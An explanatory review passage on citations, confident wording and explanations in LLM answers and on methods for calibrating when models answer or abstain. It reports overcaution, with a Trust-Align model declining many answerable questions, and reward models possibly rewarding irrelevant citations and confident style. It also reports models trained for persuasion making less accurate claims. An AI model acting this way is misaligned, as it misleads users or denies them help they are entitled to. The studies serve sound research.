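In Ding, Facciani and colleagues' *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), 303 people typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations relevant to the answer, found by a search, while others saw random citations taken from a different person's question. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and five raised it hardly more than one. Random citations earned 0.27 points less trust than relevant ones, but still about 0.1 points more than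 no citations. The 0.39 and 0.27 estimates each have a standard error of about 0.09, so the gain from random citations is uncertain.

The penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. If only those participants could tell a random link from a relevant one, the checked answers would have had to lose about 2.7 points each to lower the average by 0.27. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only 0.18 below the average for answers with no citations (7.73). Chance differences between the 87 people who got random links and the 110 who got relevant ones probably explain much of the gap.

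Participants who checked a citation gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the idea that people monitor what they distrust, so doubt may have led to checking rather than the reverse. Checking a random citation didn't lower people's trust in the system's later answers.

Both experiments took place in March and April 2024, when fewer people had used AI search, and habits may have changed since. Their strongest shared finding is that links slightly raise the trust people report, mostly among those who never check where the links lead.

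### Choosing between two cited answers

Comparisons between answers come closer than ratings of single answers to showing how much a reader would give up for better sourcing. On Search Arena, a public website, visitors asked whatever they liked, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the better one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 of these votes from spring 2025.

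They used the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that answer A beats answer B:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $z$ is the normalised difference between their answers in a feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to that feature. If the models are equally strong and $\gamma$ is 0.29, an answer that scores one unit higher on the feature wins about 57% of the time.

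A language model compared each cited page with the claim attached to it in roughly 800 conversations. Voters favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Many of the irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot because they linked to pages on a related subject or accompanied claims that differed only slightly from the source.

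These are correlations, and the amount of content in an answer may explain part of the pattern. Answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of every kind, and voters also liked longer answers. Votes reflect personal taste as well as quality. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, found a different pattern among scientists. Their website works in a similar way, but the questions are about research literature, and the first votes came from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers.

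| More of this feature | Miroyan and colleagues, general public | Zhao and colleagues, mainly researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Citations of any kind | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15, including contradicting ones |

The researchers penalised a bad citation about as much as they rewarded a good one, and the number of citations hardly mattered to them.

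Expertise is the obvious explanation, because a scientist may know a cited paper and recognise that it doesn't say what the answer claims. The citations made this easier by giving authors and years in the text, so a knowledgeable reader could identify a paper without opening it.

But the two websites differed in other ways. SciArena gave both models the same thirty passages and removed most differences in formatting, so voters had fewer superficial features to notice. Its voters, who were researchers, also had an hour of training first. Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so some of the penalty they found may be for contradictions alone. Separating these explanations would require showing the same pairs of answers to both kinds of reader.

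*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. It separated the number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly an answer draws on different sources. An answer with citations one standard deviation more diverse was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win. With diversity held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. Citing the same few papers repeatedly therefore doesn't seem to impress researchers.

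Hou and colleagues also examined 169 comparisons by readers with doctoral-level expertise. These readers penalised mismatches, which were citation numbers in the text with no entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never mentioned. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Readers can see these faults without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that they checked whether the sources supported the claims. Their preference for longer answers was much stronger, at 21.4 points.

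Careful readers exist, but the best evidence for them comes from experts judging answers in fields they know. Most people use AI search for subjects they don't know well.

### Firm wording

People can also accept an answer because of its wording, before they have weighed the evidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Participants read a difficult geography question and only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

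On average, people relied on 65% of the replies that opened with strong certainty. Rathi and colleagues multiplied this rate by the share of strongly worded answers that models got wrong on a multiple-choice exam. The table gives the results for GPT-4o as percentages.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded replies that people relied on | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
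| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 11.7 |

The last row is a calculation, not a count of people's mistakes. It assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which the experiment couldn't test because participants never saw the answers. The two figures used in the calculation also come from different questions.

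A reliance rate of 65% isn't necessarily too high, either. When GPT-4o sounded certain in English, it was right 89% of the time, and accepting such an answer may be sensible if looking it up takes effort. The same rate would be reckless with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, because 70% of its strongly worded answers in Japanese were wrong. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which kind of model wrote an answer.

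Hedges aren't a simple solution either. GPT-4o hedged more than half of its answers in Japanese, whose speakers routinely use tentative phrases. But participants relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones at every level of certainty, even when the replies were hedged. This is unexpected, because Terranova and colleagues found that confident phrases conveyed less certainty to their Japanese readers than to their other readers. The groups of readers differed, which could explain the contrast, but it also fits the distinction between how sure a phrase sounds and whether people act on it.

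The models in this study used phrases such as "I'm certain" or "I think" because the prompt included examples of them. Without such prompting, their answers rarely include any expression of confidence. They are usually plain statements such as "The answer is…", which people tend to rely on even more than on emphatic ones.

### Explanations and correct reliance

Longer explanations, like firm wording, can make people more confident in an answer, even when answers with longer explanations are no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, where they asked people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be correct. People also overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Rewriting the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence reduced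 this overestimation.

To find out whether explanations help people decide well, a study has to record how people respond to both right and wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a paragraph of text or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the system. They could change their answer at each stage.

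| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The system's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools, and the result was very different. Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the AI system was right on 60% of them. If $g$ is the share of the system's right answers that a person adopts, and $r$ is the share of its wrong answers that the person replaces with the correct one, the person's accuracy is

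$$0.6g + 0.4r$$

Someone who always follows the system has $g=1$ and $r=0$, and scores 60%. The table shows what each group of 20 people did.

| Shown with the system's answer | Right answers adopted ($g$) | Wrong answers corrected ($r$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
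| A model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw only the answer would have done better by following the system every time, so their main problem was relying on it too little. The model's explanations led people to accept more of the right answers and catch more of the wrong ones, but people who saw them still failed to correct over half of the system's errors.

The type of task probably explains the difference. A reader can check a verbal argument against the question step by step and find the error, but a written account of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, people who saw a model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. However, with 20 people in each group, the differences between forms of support fell just short of statistical significance.

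Answers from supplied text could resemble either case. A reader can check an explanation against a passage on the screen, as in the logic questions. But when the explanation summarises a long report or twenty web pages that the reader hasn't opened, the reader has little besides its fluency to judge it by.

### Facts and changes of belief

So far the effects of presentation have been modest, but facts and evidence can change what people believe much more. Earlier research found that a conversation with an AI model can substantially weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Just the Facts* (November 2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to find out why by removing possible causes one at a time.

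In two experiments, 2,193 American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained their reasons. A model restated the belief in a sentence, and the participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a model that argued against it, and rated their confidence in the same sentence again. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2.

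Most changes to this procedure made little difference. The effect persisted when the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, instructed the model to inform instead of persuade, or halved the length of its replies. A single tailored message also worked, without any conversation. A comparison group talked to the model about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, so that the researchers could account for any decline in ratings that would have happened anyway.

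Of the changes tested, only an instruction to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning substantially weakened the effect. The model still told people that the theory was false, but had to persuade them by other means. So people probably did not simply defer to a machine they considered neutral, nor were they simply won over by its friendliness. The result for shorter replies also suggests that length affects belief less than preference, as long as the relevant facts remain.

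The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the reasoning, because that instruction removed both. Costello and colleagues also didn't test a version where the model argued with false evidence, so their results don't show that the facts had to be true.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims. Prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 27%, and extra training raised it by up to 51%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make their claims less accurate, yet people still moved towards the models' positions.

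### Why true and false conclusions persuade in the same way

These results don't require readers to be careless. A reader who meets a detailed argument for a conclusion $C$ can update their belief by Bayes' rule. If $D$ is the fact that such an argument exists,

$$\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(\text{not } C\mid D)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}\times\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid \text{not } C)}$$

The last fraction is how often people see detailed arguments for true conclusions, divided by how often they see them for false ones. Suppose that, in a reader's experience of human writing, 80% of true conclusions but only 20% of false ones came with specific figures and sources, because inventing such details takes time and can damage a writer's reputation. The fraction is then four, and a reader who was 50% confident in a conclusion should become 80% confident after seeing such details.

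Now suppose a model writes an equally detailed argument for 90% of true conclusions and 80% of false ones. The fraction falls to 1.125, and the same reader should move only to about 53%. A reader who keeps using the old fraction will still reach 80%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how treating detail as evidence, a sound habit before, can cause errors when detail takes little effort to produce.

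The same habit also lets people correct their mistakes. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after reading good counterevidence has responded to detail correctly under the formula. If readers became more suspicious of all detailed answers, they would accept fewer false conclusions and also fewer true ones. To tell the two apart, they usually need to check the facts against a source.

Checking each detail of an answer against the supplied text may not be enough to catch an unsupported conclusion. The details in the contractor's answer are all in the files, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Irrelevant citations are hard to catch for a similar reason. The cited page exists and may be accurate, so the reader has to notice that it isn't relevant to the claim.

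### How readers' preferences could shape models

Readers' preferences may also influence how models write. Developers commonly collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would choose. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose answers partly for their length, firm tone or number of links, the reward model can learn to give answers with those features higher scores, and the language model will learn to write such answers.

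The choice of who compares the answers could greatly affect what a language model learns about citations. Going by the coefficients from the two voting websites, a reward model that copied the public's votes on Search Arena would give an irrelevant citation 93% as much credit as a supporting one (0.27 divided by 0.29). Training would then do almost nothing to make a language model find the better source. A reward model that copied the researchers' votes on SciArena would subtract about as much for a bad citation as it added for a good one.

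The argument has three steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each one. Readers favour some features of an answer that have little to do with how well the answer is supported, but the studies of these preferences are correlational, and experts partly disagree with the public.

The evidence that reward models learn the same preferences is mixed. Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the pairs of answers that people had compared. Only one, Skywork-Critic-70B, had been specially trained as a reward model. It had no noticeable preference for longer answers in either set of comparisons, whereas Gemma and Qwen preferred them in both. On the SciArena pairs, Skywork was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations. It therefore lacked two of the biases that the argument predicts, at least on scientific questions, though other reward models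 may differ.

In another test, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text unchanged. Shuffling the words in titles or changing the years of publication reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The judges couldn't open the sources, so they could react to a reference that looked wrong but not to one that looked normal and failed to support its claim. A reward model that can't open sources can't reliably reward answers for being supported by them, whatever preferences it has learned.

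The last step, from reward to a more confident style, has the least direct evidence. Rathi and colleagues mention two explanations suggested in earlier work. Training on preferences may make models sound certain because people prefer answers that sound certain, or models may learn the pattern from online forums in their training text. Rathi and colleagues didn't compare models before and after preference training, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

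Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately trained models to be persuasive, and accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The same may not apply to ordinary preference training, in which raters choose the better answer and can vote against one if they notice an error.

Other kinds of training could produce the same confident style. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3 got worse at abstaining after training that rewarded verifiably correct answers, a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on comparisons of the same answers. Raters for one copy would have to open the sources before voting, while raters for the other would see only the finished answers. If the second copy made more unsupported claims in a more certain tone, that would be good evidence that readers' preferences had caused the difference.

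## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to answer

Before showing the contractor the answer "sixteen weeks", software can estimate how likely it is to be right and withhold it if that probability is too low. The minimum acceptable probability depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### The decision rule

The penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers in tests can also tell a system when to answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing, an answer with a probability $p$ of being right is worth giving when its expected score is above zero:

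$$p-(1-p)c>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses three points, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.75. Kalai and colleagues think the penalty would ideally match the real harm of an error, but that harm varies too much between problems and users for a public test, so they would state a threshold in the instructions instead. A company running its own assistant can choose a penalty more easily because it knows how its staff use the answers.

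When a model declines to answer, someone usually has to look the answer up. If the score deducts $a$ points for this, the threshold falls to $(c-a)/(1+c)$. With $c=3$ and $a=0.5$, it is 0.625.

The rule depends on the true probability, but software has only an estimate. If a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, its confidence exceeds the 0.75 threshold, so it answers and loses an average of $0.4\times3-0.6=0.6$ points per question. It would score higher if it declined to answer these questions.

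Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models did not base their decisions to answer on their stated confidence, and that this confidence was itself poorly calibrated. They gave models very hard exam questions, stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and allowed them to abstain. The models answered almost everything whatever the penalty, even when the prompt told them to base the decision on their confidence. The researchers then used software to decide, from the penalty and each model's stated confidence, whether to answer or abstain. For penalties of ten points or more, this raised the scores of all ten models. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, went from −0.517 to −0.169 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.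 Gemini's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of about 50 percentage points.

Other models do use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but they apply their own threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained more often as its confidence fell, but it still answered half the time at 38.6% confidence. By the rule above, that threshold makes sense if an error loses about 0.63 points. When the prompt set a different threshold, Gemma adjusted, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. Software can enforce a threshold exactly, but it still needs an estimate of $p$, which is harder to get.

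### Selective generation

Models answer many questions correctly even when the context is insufficient, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's rating of its own answer. For open models, they sampled twenty answers and repeatedly asked the model whether an answer was correct. That many queries would cost too much with proprietary models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

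A logistic regression combines the clues. If $r$ is the self-rating and $s$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, the estimated chance of a right answer has the form

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1r+w_2s)}}$$

The regression's weights come from questions whose answers are known. The system then answers only when the score passes a chosen threshold, a method called selective generation. A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and usually raises accuracy on those questions. Because the regression is separate from the model, a hospital and a fiction-writing service could use the same model with different thresholds.

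Adding the label to the self-rating raised Gemma 27B's accuracy on HotpotQA by over 10% when the model answered only its highest-scoring questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the same dataset rose by over 5% when it answered about 70% of questions. Gemma's accuracy did not improve on Musique, where the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and Joren and colleagues suggest that its self-rating already predicted most of the errors.

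The label came from a 24-billion-parameter model with a small context window, so the model read the context in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labeled the whole context sufficient if any piece was. This method could label a sufficient context insufficient when the chain of facts needed for the answer was split between pieces.

Running such a large labeller alongside a small model takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried to train two small models to abstain on their own. They fine-tuned each on 2,000 questions, and in some runs they changed the target answer to "I don't know" for a fifth of those questions. The table gives the percentage of all questions that the models answered wrongly after fine-tuning.

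| Fine-tuning | Llama, Musique | Llama, HotpotQA | Mistral, Musique | Mistral, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 22.8 | 59.4 | 44.2 |
| Correct answers only | 39.4 | 33.0 | 68.6 | 56.6 |
| "I don't know" for a random fifth | 36.0 | 32.2 | 75.8 | 57.6 |
| "I don't know" for a fifth, all with insufficient context | 36.2 | 31.6 | 74.8 | 56.8 |

Every training run increased errors, possibly because of the mix of training examples. Over half of the contexts in the evaluation sets were insufficient. If the training sets were similar, even the last run paired about 700 insufficient contexts with definite answers, so it mostly taught the models to answer without enough evidence.

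### SuffiCE and evidence states

A yes-or-no label for whether the evidence is sufficient treats a context with two of three necessary facts the same as one with none. It also doesn't account for which model will answer. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) replace the label with a probability in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model to predict, before it answers, how often it would be right given the evidence.

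In this study, an evidence state is a question together with one selection of evidence. Each question has several states, ranging from almost no evidence to all of it. In one set, from MuSiQue, each question requires three linked facts, each in its own paragraph. Apart from a state with the question alone, every state has three paragraphs, with irrelevant ones replacing any that were left out, so that a model can't judge the evidence by its length. The other two sets ask for a medical diagnosis, and their states add different examinations and tests to the patient's history.

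The answering model then attempts each state $x$ ten times, and the share of correct attempts is its success rate $\hat p(x)$. A copy of the model gets the same evidence with a prompt to reply A if the information is enough to answer, or S to seek more. It doesn't have to write the letter. Software reads the raw scores, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_S$, that the copy gives to the two letters and converts them into a confidence:

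$$q(x)=\frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_S}}$$

A lead of 1.1 for A, for instance, gives a confidence of 0.75. Training adjusts the copy to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal L(x)=-\hat p(x)\log q(x)-(1-\hat p(x))\log(1-q(x))$$

which is smallest when $q(x)=\hat p(x)$. If the success rate is 0.2, a confidence of 0.96 has a loss of about 2.58, and a confidence of 0.2 has a loss of 0.50.

Li and colleagues train on many states of each question because calibration alone doesn't make confidence follow the evidence. Suppose every question has two states, one with a success rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.9. A model that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of its answers are right, but it can't tell the good state from the bad one. For a question with $m$ states, the squared error splits into two parts:

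$$\frac1m\sum_s(q_s-p_s)^2=(\bar q-\bar p)^2+\frac1m\sum_s\big[(q_s-\bar q)-(p_s-\bar p)\big]^2$$

Here $p_s$ is the true success probability in state $s$, and bars mark averages over the question's states. The first part is the error in average confidence, which is zero in this example. The second part is the error from confidence not rising and falling with the evidence, which is 0.16 here and can't be reduced by any constant confidence.

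One test case is a newborn with a swollen abdomen and green vomit. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that only a biopsy can confirm. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Evidence | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History, examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History, X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
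| History, X-ray, biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the untrained model would answer in every state, while the trained model would wait for the biopsy. The trained model is still too confident without the biopsy. If the penalty for an error were only one point, the threshold would be 0.5, and the trained model would answer from the X-ray even though such answers are right only 40% of the time.

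The next table gives the overall results for the two largest models. Platt scaling, the strongest simple alternative, adjusts all of a model's confidences with one fitted curve, without changing their order.

| Model and questions | Brier, untrained | Brier, Platt scaling | Brier, SuffiCE | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, emergency patients | 0.219 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.686 | 0.844 |
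| Kimi K2.6, exam cases | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| Kimi K2.6, MuSiQue | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, emergency patients | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.788 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, exam cases | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.744 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.738 | 0.830 |

For Kimi, Platt scaling, a far simpler method, achieves most of the improvement in the Brier score. It doesn't provide SuffiCE's better ordering of questions by confidence, which determines which ones a system declines. When a model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, SuffiCE cut the share of wrong answers from 10.1% to 4.5% for emergency patients and from 34.6% to 26.0% for exam cases. On MuSiQue the share fell only from 60.6% to 57.4%, because the model can't answer most of those states. Even among the tenth of MuSiQue answers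 it was most confident about, 31% were wrong.

SuffiCE defines enough evidence differently from Joren and colleagues. It counts a state as good if the model tends to answer correctly, even from parametric knowledge, which the MuSiQue prompt explicitly allowed. High confidence therefore predicts that the answer is true, not that the evidence supports it. Conversely, on one MuSiQue question, Qwen3.5-9B had all three supporting paragraphs but answered correctly in only two of ten attempts.

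The method also requires questions with known answers. A developer who replaces the answering model has to measure the success rates again, because they change with the model. The estimator can be a different model than the one that answers. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen learned to predict Kimi's success about as well as Kimi itself did.

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require labelled answers. The researchers computed a model's average token probability for each of its answers, then trained it to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions where this average was low. The average separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. But the training can't correct a false answer that the model gives with high probability, because it treats high-probability answers as ones to keep.

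### Training on noisy passages

NOVA trains a model to cope with useless and misleading passages, whereas SuffiCE varies how much useful evidence the model has. Liu and colleagues start from three rules. The model should rely on its own knowledge if the passages contradict each other, ignore any that are irrelevant, and rely on its own knowledge if none is helpful. It should adjust its stated confidence accordingly each time.

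Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote misleading passages for HotpotQA questions to make training examples. The model being trained wrote several responses to each question, judging every passage before giving an answer and a confidence. Software kept the responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, then chose from these the one whose confidence was closest to the outcome. This left about 2,000 examples for fine-tuning. The table gives the average calibration error on four sets of questions.

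| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B version | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 7B version | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 |

Just putting the rules in the prompt produced between a third and two-thirds of the improvement. Training on the answers and confidences without the passage judgements helped less than NOVA and made both DeepSeek models worse, so the judgements seem to matter. NOVA also helped with passages from a real search engine, although its training passages were artificial. But all four averages remain above 0.25, a level Liu and colleagues call unsatisfactory.

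NOVA's rules work better for trivia questions than for questions about company files. If two policy documents disagree about parental leave, a model's general knowledge can't help it choose between them. NOVA would lower the stated confidence, which is useful, but the model would still give an answer that the files don't support.

### Reinforcement learning

Models can also be trained to decide when to abstain. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), points out that a fixed penalty like this sets a single confidence threshold for answering, here 0.5. Its method trains one model to follow whatever threshold the user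 states.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed scheme but refines the scores. A right answer scores $1-0.5(1-k)^2$ and a wrong one scores $-1-0.5k^2$, where $k$, the model's confidence, is the average probability of the answer's tokens. A wrong answer therefore scores about −1.41 at 90% confidence and about −1.05 at 30%. The score for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If four attempts gave an answer, abstaining scores about 0.47 when all four were wrong and about −0.47 when all four were right.

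They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, supplying five Wikipedia passages with each question. Calibration error fell by 30.8% on average, and answers were right more often than with TruthRL on all three datasets. The effect on the number of useful answers is less clear. The table shows what Llama's published scores imply for 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last two columns show scores calculated with the decision rule's points.

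| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if $c=1$ | Score if $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, told to abstain if unsure | 27.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 | −9.1 | −82.3 |
| TruthRL | 33.7 | 19.4 | 46.9 | 14.3 | −24.5 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 | 14.4 | −9.8 |

CalibraRL gave about seven fewer wrong answers but also about seven fewer right ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains ($c = 1$), the two methods tie. If it loses three times as many ($c = 3$), CalibraRL is clearly better, but a model that declined every question would beat both. On TriviaQA, an easier set, 80% of CalibraRL's answers were right, which is enough for a positive score even when $c$ is 3. With Qwen, CalibraRL also beat TruthRL on average when $c$ was 1, by 20.9 points to 15.4.

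These rewards also use a weak measure of confidence, average token probability, which Terranova and colleagues found mostly tracks fluency in free text.

### Hedged wording

A system can also give the answer but word it less firmly. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the answering model unchanged and has a second model rewrite its output. "Retrieval" in the title refers to looking up hedging phrases, not evidence.

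In the best-performing version, the model answers a question twenty times, and its confidence is the share of answers that have the most common meaning. A curve fitted on questions with known answers corrects that figure. The software then searches a prepared list for phrases that convey about the same confidence, and a second model works one into the answer. If a model was right only 60% of the time when all twenty answers had the same meaning, such an answer would get a phrase that conveys roughly 60% confidence.

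On five open models, this method cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the benchmark. It did better than asking the models to hedge, and better than giving the second model the corrected figure without the list of phrases. However, three small language models rated the wording in place of human readers. Yeh and colleagues checked the models' ratings against human ratings, but people differ in how they interpret hedges.

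Agreement between samples is also risky to rely on when a passage is missing, because models can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Even a well-chosen hedge doesn't supply the missing evidence. "Contractors possibly get sixteen weeks" is fairer than the unhedged version, but the files still contain no figure for contractors.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

Training a model to abstain can make it decline too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models already trained with a method called Trust-Align. The smaller one, with three billion parameters, correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, while every model without Trust-Align attempted at least 78.7%.

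After its training, Trust-Align 3B declined 395 answerable questions. It had answered 43.2% of them correctly before the training, so it lost about 170 right answers. On the questions it still attempted, its accuracy before the training had been only slightly higher, at 50.3%. The training therefore mainly made the model decline more often and did little to help it pick out the questions it was likely to get wrong. The test used a different setting from the one Trust-Align was designed for, which may have made the results worse.

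*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) suggests that this happens because abstaining is the easier way to earn reward early in training. A model can earn the reward for abstaining just by abstaining, but to earn the reward for answering, it has to accept the evidence and get the answer right. The paper proposes adding irrelevant passages to examples that contain the answer, so that the model has to learn to answer from messy evidence too.

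### New subjects and added computation

A threshold that works on one subject may fail on another. Li and colleagues trained SuffiCE on each of two sets of medical questions and tested it on the other. Its ranking of cases by confidence transferred in both directions, with AUROC rising from 0.746 to 0.779 in one and from 0.689 to 0.746 in the other, but its confidence levels did not transfer. An estimator trained on the harder exam cases was too cautious with emergency patients, and its Brier score was 0.167, worse than the untrained model's 0.124. A hospital using an estimator trained elsewhere could therefore trust it to rank cases, but would need some local cases with known answers to set the threshold.

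Other methods also transfer unevenly. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA scored 9.7 points per 100 on Natural Questions with $c=1$, but −1.4 on HotpotQA. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier research in which abstention learned through fine-tuning carried over poorly to new domains. One exception is *Abstain-R1* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to teach a three-billion-parameter model to decline and explain what was missing. The model also declined more reliably on two benchmarks that were not part of its training.

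The methods differ in when they need extra computation. CalibraRL needs none when a user asks a question. SuffiCE adds one short pass through a model, though its training needed between 7,000 and 15,000 sampled answers for each model and dataset. Sampling twenty answers, as Yeh and colleagues do, multiplies the computation for every question.

### Searching again

When the evidence is too thin, a system that can search may do so instead of answering or declining. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an error loses three, and declining scores 0. If the current answer has a 60% chance of being right, answering now has an expected score of −0.6. Suppose another search uses up 0.1 points and is equally likely to raise that chance to 95% or lower it to 25%. At 95% the system answers, for an expected 0.8 points, and at 25% it declines. Searching therefore has an expected score of $0.5\times0.8-0.1=0.3$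 points, the highest of the three choices.

Agents often answer too early or keep searching too long. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents correctly judged that a source was giving them nothing useful but kept querying it. Telling them the cost of each call, or showing them how many useless results they had received, did little to make them stop based on the evidence. The effective fix was an enforced step in which the surrounding software used the agents' judgements to decide whether to stop.

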